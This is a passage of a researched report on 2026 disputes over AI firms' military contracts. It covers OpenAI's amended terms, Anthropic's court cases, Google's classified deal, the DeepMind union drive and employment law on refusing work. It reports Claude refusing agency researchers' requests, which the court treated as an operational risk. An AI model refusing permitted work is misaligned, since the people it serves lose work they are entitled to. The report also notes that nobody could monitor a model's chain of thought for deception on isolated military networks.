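| Military intelligence agencies | Not excluded | The department "affirmed" that agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Unchanged |

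The new terms on surveillance are a clear improvement. The original wording ruled out only unconstrained monitoring, so it seemed to permit monitoring under some constraint. It also did not stop agencies from buying phone location records and similar data, which they can do without a warrant. But because the new terms use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", they may not cover information about Americans that an agency picks up while watching somebody else. The two clauses that OpenAI quoted do not mention the exclusion of the NSA, which the company could end by signing another agreement. Foreigners gained no protection, although leaders had told the staff meeting that foreign surveillance troubled them most about the deal. On 3 March the parties had still not formally signed the new language, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

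The largest gap concerns autonomous weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, said the amendment significantly improved the contract on surveillance, but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons or claim to. The contract bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct such weapons only where another rule already requires human control, a condition that Anthropic's red line did not have. If Pentagon policy allowed a weapon to select and attack targets by itself, the contract's clause would not stop the Pentagon from using an OpenAI model to direct it.

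OpenAI gives two main reasons for confidence that this will not happen. It supplies its models only through the cloud, while it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is an obstacle for a drone that loses contact with its base, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected weapon. The company also says that the contract fixes today's laws and policies as the standard, even if the government later changes them. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives the date of one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous systems, but the clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date.

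### The employees' brief and the two court cases

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had designated the company under two laws. The first, which Congress passed after a 2010 review of threats to military computer systems, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law before Lin in San Francisco and the designation under the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

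Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. The signatories included Jeff Dean and Alex Turner, who was then still at Google DeepMind. They acted in a personal capacity, through the advocacy group Protect Democracy. Its page *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes their main claim, that even the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle" lethal targeting without human control. They also opposed making such systems available for the mass surveillance of Americans. They acknowledged "various ways to establish these guardrails", so people who disagreed about Anthropic's contract could still sign. They warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI.

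Lin accepted that warning. She temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She cited the brief, which she attributed to 38 employees, as evidence that the measures discouraged debate. The government had not disputed this point, so the brief probably did not decide the case.

Lin's main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, in which he complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model after delivering it. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors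 to stop all business with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered whether the designation was lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI "during an active military conflict", the war with Iran.

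On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited Claude's refusals to researchers at one agency and evidence that Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company never changed the model again. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the judges also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires malicious intent.

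Lin and the appeals court drew opposite conclusions from largely the same record. She noted, for example, that the agency where Claude refused questions had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix the problem. The majority reasonably argued that a commander cannot rely on a model that might refuse a task in battle, whatever the reason, but it read the law very broadly. Anthropic objects that this reading turns a statute about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

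Both rulings remain in force. Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, while the September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts. Contractors have to remove it only if the department tells them to in writing. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

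Anthropic has survived the dispute. It went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, though Michael said on television the next day that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. But the injunction had protected Anthropic from the harshest measures for most of the year. Anthropic told Lin that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. A smaller company, or one that lost in both courts, might not have held out.

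### Who should decide how armed forces use AI

Trump and Hegseth based their public case on democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and can vote him out, but they did not elect Amodei or the engineers who signed the letter. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Altman made a milder version of the argument, saying it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. The concern goes beyond one administration, since a supplier that could block domestic surveillance could also, with different convictions, block help to an ally under attack.

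Joel Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a company that supplies technology a mission depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. Michael says Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to request an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, a commander might have to wait for a software company's permission during an attack.

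Anthropic's defenders reply that selling a product on conditions is different from commanding an army. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to sell at all, so the remaining disagreement is whether it may sell for some uses and exclude others in advance. The Pentagon had bought Claude on those terms for about two years. The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that decides case by case during operations, but much weaker against limits that both sides know before they sign.

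Another reply is that elected government includes Congress, which did not vote on the "any lawful use" requirement. The requirement came from a memorandum by Hegseth. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, argues that privacy law is decades behind what AI tools can reveal about people, and that both Congress and companies must act. This supports using contract limits until Congress acts. If Congress debated mass surveillance with AI and explicitly authorised it, a company could still refuse to take part, but it could no longer argue that legislators had not considered the matter.

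The employees' brief relied on their technical expertise. Elected officials can decide how much risk to accept from an autonomous weapon, but they need engineers to tell them how often it will fail. That expertise alone gives engineers more of a duty to warn officials than a right to forbid the weapon's use, especially as the Pentagon tests models itself before using them. Engineers have a stronger claim to refuse to do the work themselves, because a government's authority over its army does not extend to every civilian who could be useful to it.

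How far a company's refusal overrides an elected government depends largely on whether the government can find another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from. If he was right, Anthropic's refusal left the decision with him and only meant that he had to buy elsewhere. The argument for compulsion is stronger when only one company can provide what the government needs. Anthropic came closer to that position in April, when it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and several agencies sought access to it despite the designation. But the Pentagon had found a replacement for the work disputed in February before the day was over.

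## Google's classified contract and the union drive at DeepMind, 2026

Google accepted the Pentagon's terms two months after OpenAI did, so its employees had more time to campaign, but they did not prevent the agreement. On 27 April 2026, news outlets reported both that more than 600 employees had asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified work and that Google had agreed to it. Several objectors later resigned, and others at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to win union recognition.

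Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, gave the fullest account of the campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July. The New York Times separately reported two important parts of it, his petition and the Pentagon's doubts about Google. Turner is the only source for his private conversations with executives, and he has chosen not to describe the most important one.

### From immigration enforcement to the Pentagon

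Turner objected to Google's work for immigration agencies before he objected to its military contracts. In January, officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies responsible. Google told critics that immigration agents used ordinary commercial services. Turner thought this missed the point, because he objected to the customer rather than the kind of service.

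In early February Turner wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful". Dean suggested that he email the company's top executives, and when none of them replied, Dean agreed to have lunch with him in March. Before they met, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. Turner's more urgent aim was now to stop Google from accepting an "any lawful use" clause.

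Turner also looked for help outside the company. On 25 February he attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. By his account, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed on stage to seek a statement in Anthropic's support, and the association promised to poll its members. It held no poll and made no statement. One reason an organiser gave Turner was that Anthropic had already stood firm by itself. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration also played a part. Two days is a short time for an association to take a position on a contract dispute, but Google did not sign its contract for another two months, and the association still had not made a statement by then.

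He had more success inside Google. In a day or two, he and a few friends collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google Research on a private petition to Dean. The press initially reported more than 100 signers, probably because he was still gathering names. The petition sought protections only for Americans, to match Anthropic's red lines. Turner later regretted that by limiting it this way, he had given up part of what he wanted before any negotiation began.

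### Why Turner wanted one ally

Turner addressed his petition to Dean rather than to the person who would make the decision, hoping that Dean would put pressure on that person. Google had already ignored a large petition about its immigration contracts, and Turner assumed that its executives had learned to sit out protests and even strikes. But Dean was Google's 30th employee and one of the leaders of Gemini, its main AI model, and Turner thought the project might fall apart if Dean left.

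Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as had DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Turner reasoned that Dean had, in a sense, already promised to resign over a contract without limits, and so did not need persuading.

Turner argues that a senior employee who threatens to resign alone avoids a weakness of coalitions, which is that they can be divided. Suppose several senior people each tell Pichai they will leave if he signs. He can offer the most senior ones $15 million each to stay, and once a few accept, the rest have little reason to give up their jobs for a threat that no longer works. They also cannot tell how committed their colleagues are.

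This is sound as far as it goes, but it makes everything depend on Dean's willingness to act. Turner tried to make acting easier for him. The petition was meant to show Dean that colleagues supported him, and several senior employees privately signalled that they would take a stand if he did. None of this obliged Dean to act, and Turner had no equally strong plan if he declined.

Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts, and Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has said nothing else about the conversation. He infers from the weak terms of the eventual contract that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat would have won at least one binding provision. That inference is shaky, because Pichai could have signed despite such a threat. Dean had also done more in public than any other Google executive. He wrote against the use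 of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he signed the employees' court brief supporting Anthropic after Turner brought it to him.

### A proposal that nobody senior evaluated

Turner expected Pichai to respond to any pressure with vague promises, so he wanted Dean to have a specific text to ask for. He took holiday to write 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, and had experts in military and surveillance law comment on them. The proposed contract would have prohibited the untargeted profiling of people, for example to work out who dislikes the government, and autonomous targeting without human control, but it would have allowed uses such as missile defence.

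A seven-person body chosen by the chief scientist would have reviewed each contract. Google Cloud, which makes the sales, would have held two seats, and no review could have delayed a contract by more than ten days. The body could only have advised, so Pichai could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would have listed each time he did. To abolish the body, management would have had to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches it had found. Turner designed these rules so that management could not weaken the body as quietly as it had weakened Google's AI Principles. He also included a right of appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, mainly so that he would have something to concede.

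The proposal asked for little power and would mainly have made it embarrassing for executives to ignore objections. Its weakest part was the contract language, because the Pentagon was demanding that suppliers accept contracts without limits. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused the language. He hoped that Google would then walk away from the deal, and that Google and Anthropic together would be too large for the government to punish easily.

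After a week of trying to send the document up through managers, Turner messaged Hassabis directly on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but expected an answer to take months. Turner went back to the senior pair, pointed out that the Pentagon had set suppliers a July deadline, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he never heard from them again.

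Senior managers had assured him that Google would not accept an "any lawful use" contract. He circulated a memo arguing that it would, because it did a lot of business with the government, faced antitrust cases and had given way to officials over smaller matters. Google did accept one, and it is not clear whether the managers had misjudged their superiors or had not been told.

### The letter and the contract

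The April letter to Pichai took a harder line than Turner had. Its signers, who came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, asked Google to "reject any classified workloads". Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026). Turner signed, although he thought that a ban on all classified work, which would have excluded missile defence, drew the line in the wrong place. The practical argument for such a ban is that a supplier cannot enforce a narrower limit if it cannot see how a customer uses its model.

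The signers made up about 0.3 percent of the workforce, a far smaller share than signed the letter against Project Maven. They were also too late. Turner learned that Google had signed the contract at 11:45 that night, from a group chat on the messaging app Signal. He says the company never announced the contract to its staff.

The contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that Google has no "right to control or veto" the government's decisions on how to use the technology. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its models' safety settings at the government's request, though this term is less well supported than the others.

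| | April letter | Turner's proposal | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified work | None | Allowed within limits | Allowed for any lawful purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | Ruled out with all classified work | No targeting without human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | Ruled out with all classified work | No untargeted profiling, with more protection for foreigners | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
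| Oversight | Ethics board including employees | Review body, with a yearly report to AI staff | No veto for Google |

The clause denying Google a veto over individual operations is defensible by itself, but the contract's general limits are weak. Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* describes language under which the system "is not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That wording states an intention and does not forbid either use. OpenAI's amended contract at least provides that its system "shall not" be intentionally used for domestic surveillance. Even if a court read Google's wording as binding, the contract would still permit both uses under "appropriate" human oversight, and in practice the Pentagon would judge what was appropriate.

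Turner also raises a concern about the model itself. Developers look for signs that an AI system is deceiving people partly by reading its "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers. DeepMind's own safety framework discusses this method. Nobody at Google could read the chain of thought on an isolated military network, and Turner doubts that the military has people trained to do it. The Pentagon could train some, so this is more a reason to delay a sale than to rule one out.

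Jenn Crider, a Google spokeswoman, said the company was proud to support national security alongside other leading suppliers. She said it remained committed to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Hassabis has argued that technology companies need to work with democratic governments, and said after the 2025 revision that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied to colleagues that Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the revision, which removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance.

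Hassabis and Turner disagree about how to restrain a company. When DeepMind joined Google, Hassabis wanted safeguards that would not depend on trust. He later decided that it was more useful to earn trust and keep a say in decisions, and he doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner argues that an executive faces the same pressures as a board, but also owns shares in the company and operates with less transparency. Hassabis may have averted something worse in private, but the terms that outsiders have seen show no sign of it.

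### Signs of influence

The best evidence that employees affected the negotiations comes from the Pentagon's side. On 18 March the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the talks attributed this to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. A former official said the court brief supporting Anthropic had added to the concern, because it reminded officials of the earlier protests and suggested that Google might back out again. Turner reasonably claims some credit, since he had recruited eight of the 18 signers from DeepMind and approached Dean.

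The hesitation lasted weeks at most and did not lead to better terms. It may have worked against the employees, because a company can reassure a nervous customer by giving up its right to interfere, as Google did in its contract. Nobody has shown that this is why the terms are so weak, but officials who feared another Maven had good reason to want such terms.

Google did turn down one military project that year. On 11 February, after an internal ethics review, it left a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. Turner posted his appeal about the Pentagon on 26 February and the letter to Pichai came in April, so neither can have caused the withdrawal. Any credit due to employees probably belongs to those whose 2018 protest led Google to adopt the principles that its reviewers then began to apply.

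Turner accepts that the episode reflects well on the review process, but points out that reviewers could judge the drone project because they knew what it was for. Under a contract for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon does not have to submit each new use for review, so a reviewer who would have rejected a drone swarm may never hear of one.

### Resignations and Google's replies

Turner left on 9 June without another job. In his July essay he wrote that he knew of only one other person who had left over the contract. This was René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security. According to TechRadar, Mayrhofer told colleagues in a letter that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" and that his decision had become "unavoidable". Mayrhofer had stayed through earlier disputes. TechSpot reports that he believed Google had changed since it offered him a job in 2017, and that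 the very good people still there had less and less influence.

Two more people publicly left DeepMind in October. Andreas Kirsch, the researcher who objected to weak oversight of military work, had written an essay while still employed there that reached much the same conclusion as Turner's about relying on trust in executives.

Sofia Liguori took longer to resign. By her own account, relayed by HR NEWS, she first heard of Google's Nimbus contract with Israel when the company dismissed American colleagues for protesting against it in 2024, so the dismissals also spread the protesters' objection. The London office had no organised opposition then, and all she could think of was to wear a pro-Palestinian hoodie to work. She considered not coming back from maternity leave. Then a colleague who was leaving on ethical grounds put her in touch with a union campaign, and she stayed another year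 to organise. In this case a departing employee recruited one of the most active people who remained, whereas Hirschman feared that exit would weaken voice.

In February 2026 she helped to organise a demonstration outside the office, with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain". By October she had lost the motivation to stay. Her parting letter went much further than the contract, saying that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would "definitely be a net evil". Many people who oppose the Pentagon deal would reject that view. She also said that she knew Gemini had been used in war but had no exact list of its uses, which an ordinary employee would be unlikely to have, given how classified deployment works.

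Liguori acknowledged that colleagues were divided over military work in general, though she saw broad agreement at DeepMind on Anthropic's two red lines. Many people there accepted that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. These views help to explain why hundreds of employees signed letters and very few left.

According to Financial Express, Google told the BBC that it reviews government contracts under a consistent process, including its AI Principles, and that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and protection from retaliation. But Liguori said, "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak." Both accounts could be true because, as at Microsoft, a reporting channel offers little to someone who objects to an approved contract.

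The October departures did not change the classified contract, but they brought scrutiny to a lifetime ban on criticising Google in some British employment contracts, which Liguori had made public. Dozens of employees then discussed their contracts on an internal platform, and some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Google said that it had dropped the ban from new contracts. Staff wanted it to amend the old ones too, because it could withdraw its promise not to enforce the ban. By December the company was considering this, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

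### Jeff Dean leaves

Dean left Google in early August, after 27 years. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported his departure alongside a reorganisation in which Hassabis stepped back from some of his duties. Pichai, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, presented the changes at DeepMind as a way to speed up work on advanced AI and science. Dean then founded Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate scientific experiments, and three other prominent Google researchers joined him.

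Some people at Google connected Dean's exit with the Pentagon contract, but no public evidence supports this. Turner acknowledges that, but still praises Dean for honouring his pledge. The praise is generous, since starting a company is enough to explain his departure. Even if the contract did influence Dean, he left more than three months after Google signed it and didn't cite it as a reason, so his departure put no public pressure on the company to change the terms. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos also created no public pressure.

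Dean's exit is also weak evidence about whether Turner's plan could have worked. Google let its most admired engineer leave and kept the contract, but Turner's plan depended on a threat made before the signing, when Pichai could still have kept Dean by refusing the contract.

### The union drive

According to WIRED, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), the union campaign began more than a year before the contract, in February 2025, when Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Later reports that a Pentagon deal was close gave the campaign momentum. In April 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition.

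Only people who had already joined the union could take part in the vote, and the CWU has not published how many of them there were. Headlines wrongly described it as a vote by Google's AI staff to unionise. A Google spokesperson correctly told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage. The result shows that members were united, but it does not show the views of the rest of the roughly 1,000 people the union hoped to represent.

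In early May the CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to Google asking to represent staff at the London office. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists what the employees behind the campaign wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of the promise not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools;
- an independent ethics body;
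- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

Of these demands, a right of refusal would be the easiest for management to grant, because Google could keep every contract and excuse only the people who objected. Ending the military contracts would mean giving up customers, and leaving Nimbus would breach that contract's terms. A right of refusal would also do the least to stop the work, and it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A researcher could decline to adapt Gemini for a military customer, but she could hardly refuse to work on Gemini itself and keep her job.

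Organisers are considering a stronger tactic for that case, a "research strike" in which staff would stop improving Gemini, according to a software developer quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). The developer said that hundreds of employees had signed two petitions, which management ignored, and that questions at staff meetings had produced "non-answers". A research strike would be difficult to detect in its first weeks but could become expensive within months, because AI companies overtake one another quickly. Nobody has announced one so far. Liguori, who thinks the staff have a great deal of leverage, said in the autumn that they were not close to a strike.

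Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered to meet the unions through Acas, a public body that mediates in British labour disputes. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented the talks as a historic first, while Google called them "a standard next step" in a statement to LBC, quoted in *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Google also described the request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, which was accurate but left out the reasons people had joined a union.

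The talks ended without agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had sent human resources staff who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees both for and against a union. On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputed claims for union recognition in Britain. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would be legally binding on Google.

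Google has been more accommodating elsewhere in Britain. In November it agreed to let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 employees, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it was complying with new employment law. The agreement lets Prospect recruit but gives it no right to bargain. It does not cover DeepMind, where a separate agreement is expected.

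Steinhorn, who sympathises with the union, reported on 1 December that a vote covering about 1,200 people was coming soon. Organisers hoped that more than half of them would take part. She wrote that DeepMind had at first told staff that unions were undemocratic, and now argued that any bargaining would cover only matters such as hours and holiday pay. Employees also told her that management had grown more cautious since Liguori's revelations, perhaps partly because of the bad publicity. They thought they had leverage because DeepMind's researchers would be hard to replace. At the start of December, the committee had not announced a decision and the ballot had no public date.

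## What the law protects when an employee refuses

The unions at DeepMind could win their ballot and still have no say over Google's military contracts. British and US law mainly protects employees who take action over their own working conditions or report wrongdoing, and objecting to a lawful contract with an unpopular customer is neither. The law also gives some protection to religious beliefs and, in Britain, to other deeply held beliefs.

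Suppose a manager tells an engineer to adapt an AI model for a classified military network, and the engineer thinks the work is wrong. She might ask for reassignment, sign a joint letter, refuse the task or give the contract to a reporter. Her legal protection depends partly on where she works. Employment in California is "at will", so a company may dismiss her for any reason that no law forbids. In London, once she has two years' service (reduced to six months in January 2027), her employer needs a fair reason to dismiss her and must follow a fair procedure. But British tribunals rarely make employers take people back, so employees who win usually receive compensation.

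| What she does | California | London |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassignment | The company must try to accommodate a religious objection and may reject any other | The company must not discriminate against a religious or philosophical belief, but may have a good enough reason to say no |
| Signs a joint letter | The law protects her if the letter concerns working conditions, but probably not if it concerns only the customer | The law protects union activity and some expressions of belief, but not letters in general |
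| Refuses the task | The company may dismiss her unless the task is illegal or she has a strong religious claim | The company may discipline her, but must act fairly and may have to justify overriding her belief |
| Gives the contract to a reporter | She has almost no protection | She has protection only if the contract reveals wrongdoing and she meets strict conditions |

### Asking for reassignment

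In California, the engineer's legal position depends on whether her objection is religious. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so would cause undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the case of a postal worker who would not work on Sundays, the Supreme Court held that undue hardship means costs that are substantial for the employer's business. A company with thousands of engineers would struggle to show that reassigning one of them would meet that standard, but a start-up might succeed if she were the only person who understood the model.

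Federal rules count a moral conviction as religious if a person holds it with the strength of a traditional religious belief. A lifelong pacifist might therefore qualify, but an engineer who dislikes the current administration or thinks one contract has weak safeguards probably would not.

The closest American precedent is the case of Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who made sheet steel at the Blaw-Knox foundry in Indiana. After about a year, the company closed his department and moved him to one that built tank turrets. He would not make them, so he looked for another opening, but every remaining department worked directly on weapons. He asked the company to lay him off. It refused, so he quit in November 1975, and Indiana denied him unemployment benefits.

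The state's highest court called Thomas's decision a "personal philosophical choice" and pointed to apparent inconsistencies. He was willing to make steel that another company might turn into tanks, and a fellow Jehovah's Witness at the foundry saw nothing wrong with making turrets. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the state court in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). It held that judges should not decide whether the limits a believer sets on his work are reasonable, and that he does not need everyone in his faith to agree. *UIPL 27-81* (Walker, 1981), a US Labor Department notice, informed every state's employment agency of the ruling.

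Thomas distinguished making sheet steel from making turrets, much as an AI engineer might distinguish improving a general-purpose model from adapting it for a military customer. The ruling suggests that a court should respect that distinction if the engineer's reason is religious. But Thomas won only unemployment benefits and did not get his job back. His claim was against Indiana, because the constitutional right to practise a religion restrains governments and not private employers. The Court also confirmed that this right covers only beliefs rooted in religion.

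British law gives secular objectors more protection. The Equality Act 2010 covers philosophical beliefs, and in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) an appeal tribunal held that a conviction about man-made climate change could qualify. The belief must be serious, coherent and worthy of respect in a democratic society, and it must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. Pacifism has a strong claim to protection because the European Commission of Human Rights accepted it as a belief in 1978.

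The *Grainger* test works badly for many people who have objected to AI contracts. Andreas Kirsch thought that current models were not robust enough for military use. That is an opinion about the present state of a technology, and he might change it after better tests. A pacifist who knew nothing about models' failure rates would have a better claim to protection than an expert who had measured them.

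### Signing a joint letter

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees in the United States who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. It can include contacting an employer's customers or speaking to reporters about working conditions, according to guidance from the U.S. Department of Labor.

The engineer's difficulty is showing a link to working conditions. In a case described in Proskauer's *When Protesting Is Not Protected*, café employees joined Black Lives Matter protests in their own time. The National Labor Relations Board found that this was not protected, because the protests had not focused on any specific workplace issue. According to HR Dive, the agency took the opposite view of a protest over immigration enforcement, reasoning that workers feared raids on their workplaces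 and that stricter enforcement would tend to worsen conditions for all workers and reduce their job opportunities.

Redmond, who writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes a memo in which the board's lawyers applied this distinction to Microsoft employees who had organised a vigil and other events against the company's Israeli contracts. Microsoft had repeatedly told the organisers to move the event off its property, and dismissed them when they went ahead. The lawyers concluded that the employees mainly wanted to end the contracts and draw attention to Gaza, and that any connection with working conditions was too weak. The facts match the October 2024 vigil after which Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr.

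The memo is legal advice rather than a board ruling, so a later general counsel could take a different view. The board's docket still listed the complaint by dismissed Google staff as open when last updated. OnLabor's *The Surprising and Unintended Expansion of Mutual Aid and Protection Under Trump* argues for a broad reading, under which employees may strike over federal immigration policy because employers control so much of how it affects them. An engineer could make a similar argument if classified work forced her and her colleagues to undergo background checks, but she would struggle to extend it to what the customer does with the model.

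A letter asking that no engineer should have to do military work against her conscience therefore has a much better chance of protection than one that only asks Google to reject classified work, as the April 2026 letter did, because it concerns job duties rather than the company's choice of customers. Adding one sentence about job duties to a letter about Gaza might not be enough, since the lawyers in the Microsoft case looked at the employees' main aims.

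Even when a letter is about working conditions, the Act does not protect everyone who signs it. It excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. The directors and vice presidents who signed the April 2026 letter at Google, whose signatures probably worry executives most, would almost certainly fall outside the Act. A senior engineer who advises colleagues but has no authority over them may still be protected.

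Employees can also lose protection because of how they protest. According to Fisher Phillips' *Labor Board Confirms Employee's Uniform Protest Is Protected Activity*, the usual exceptions are unlawful, violent or disloyal acts and breaches of contract. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An engineer who publicly called her company's model dangerous without mentioning her working conditions would run a similar risk.

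Another California law might help, because it forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. The state's supreme court has read "political" broadly enough to include campaigning for a cause, so the law should protect an engineer who joins a march against autonomous weapons on a Saturday. It is less clear whether the law protects a letter attacking her employer's own contract, because the company can argue that it is disciplining her for disloyalty rather than politics.

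In London the engineer has no general right to sign a joint letter. She has more protection if she acts through an independent union, because an employer may not dismiss a worker for taking part in a union's activities at an appropriate time. If the letter expresses a protected belief, a tribunal would also ask whether the company's response was proportionate.

### What a union could bargain over

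If the DeepMind unions win recognition, the law will require Google to negotiate with them only about pay, hours and holiday, and Google need not agree to anything. The Central Arbitration Committee can impose a bargaining procedure but not a result. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also noted the law's narrow scope, but added that a union could still cause public relations problems for Google.

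To win a recognition ballot, a union used to need a majority of those voting and the votes of at least 40 percent of the whole bargaining unit. Parliament legislated in 2025 to remove the 40 percent requirement. The change will make recognition easier to win, but it does not add military contracts to the subjects on which an employer must bargain.

Legal protection for strikes is similarly limited. British law protects a union that calls a strike only if there is a trade dispute, which must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC transmitting a football final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have created a trade dispute by asking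 for a contract term excusing its members from broadcasts that could be seen in South Africa.

Parliament has since tightened the definition, so a union could not confidently rely on Denning's suggestion. But the suggestion does show why the DeepMind staff's demand for an individual right to refuse is legally useful. A strike for that right would concern the employees' own duties, whereas a strike to end the Pentagon contract would probably be political and leave the union open to an injunction.

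### Refusing the task

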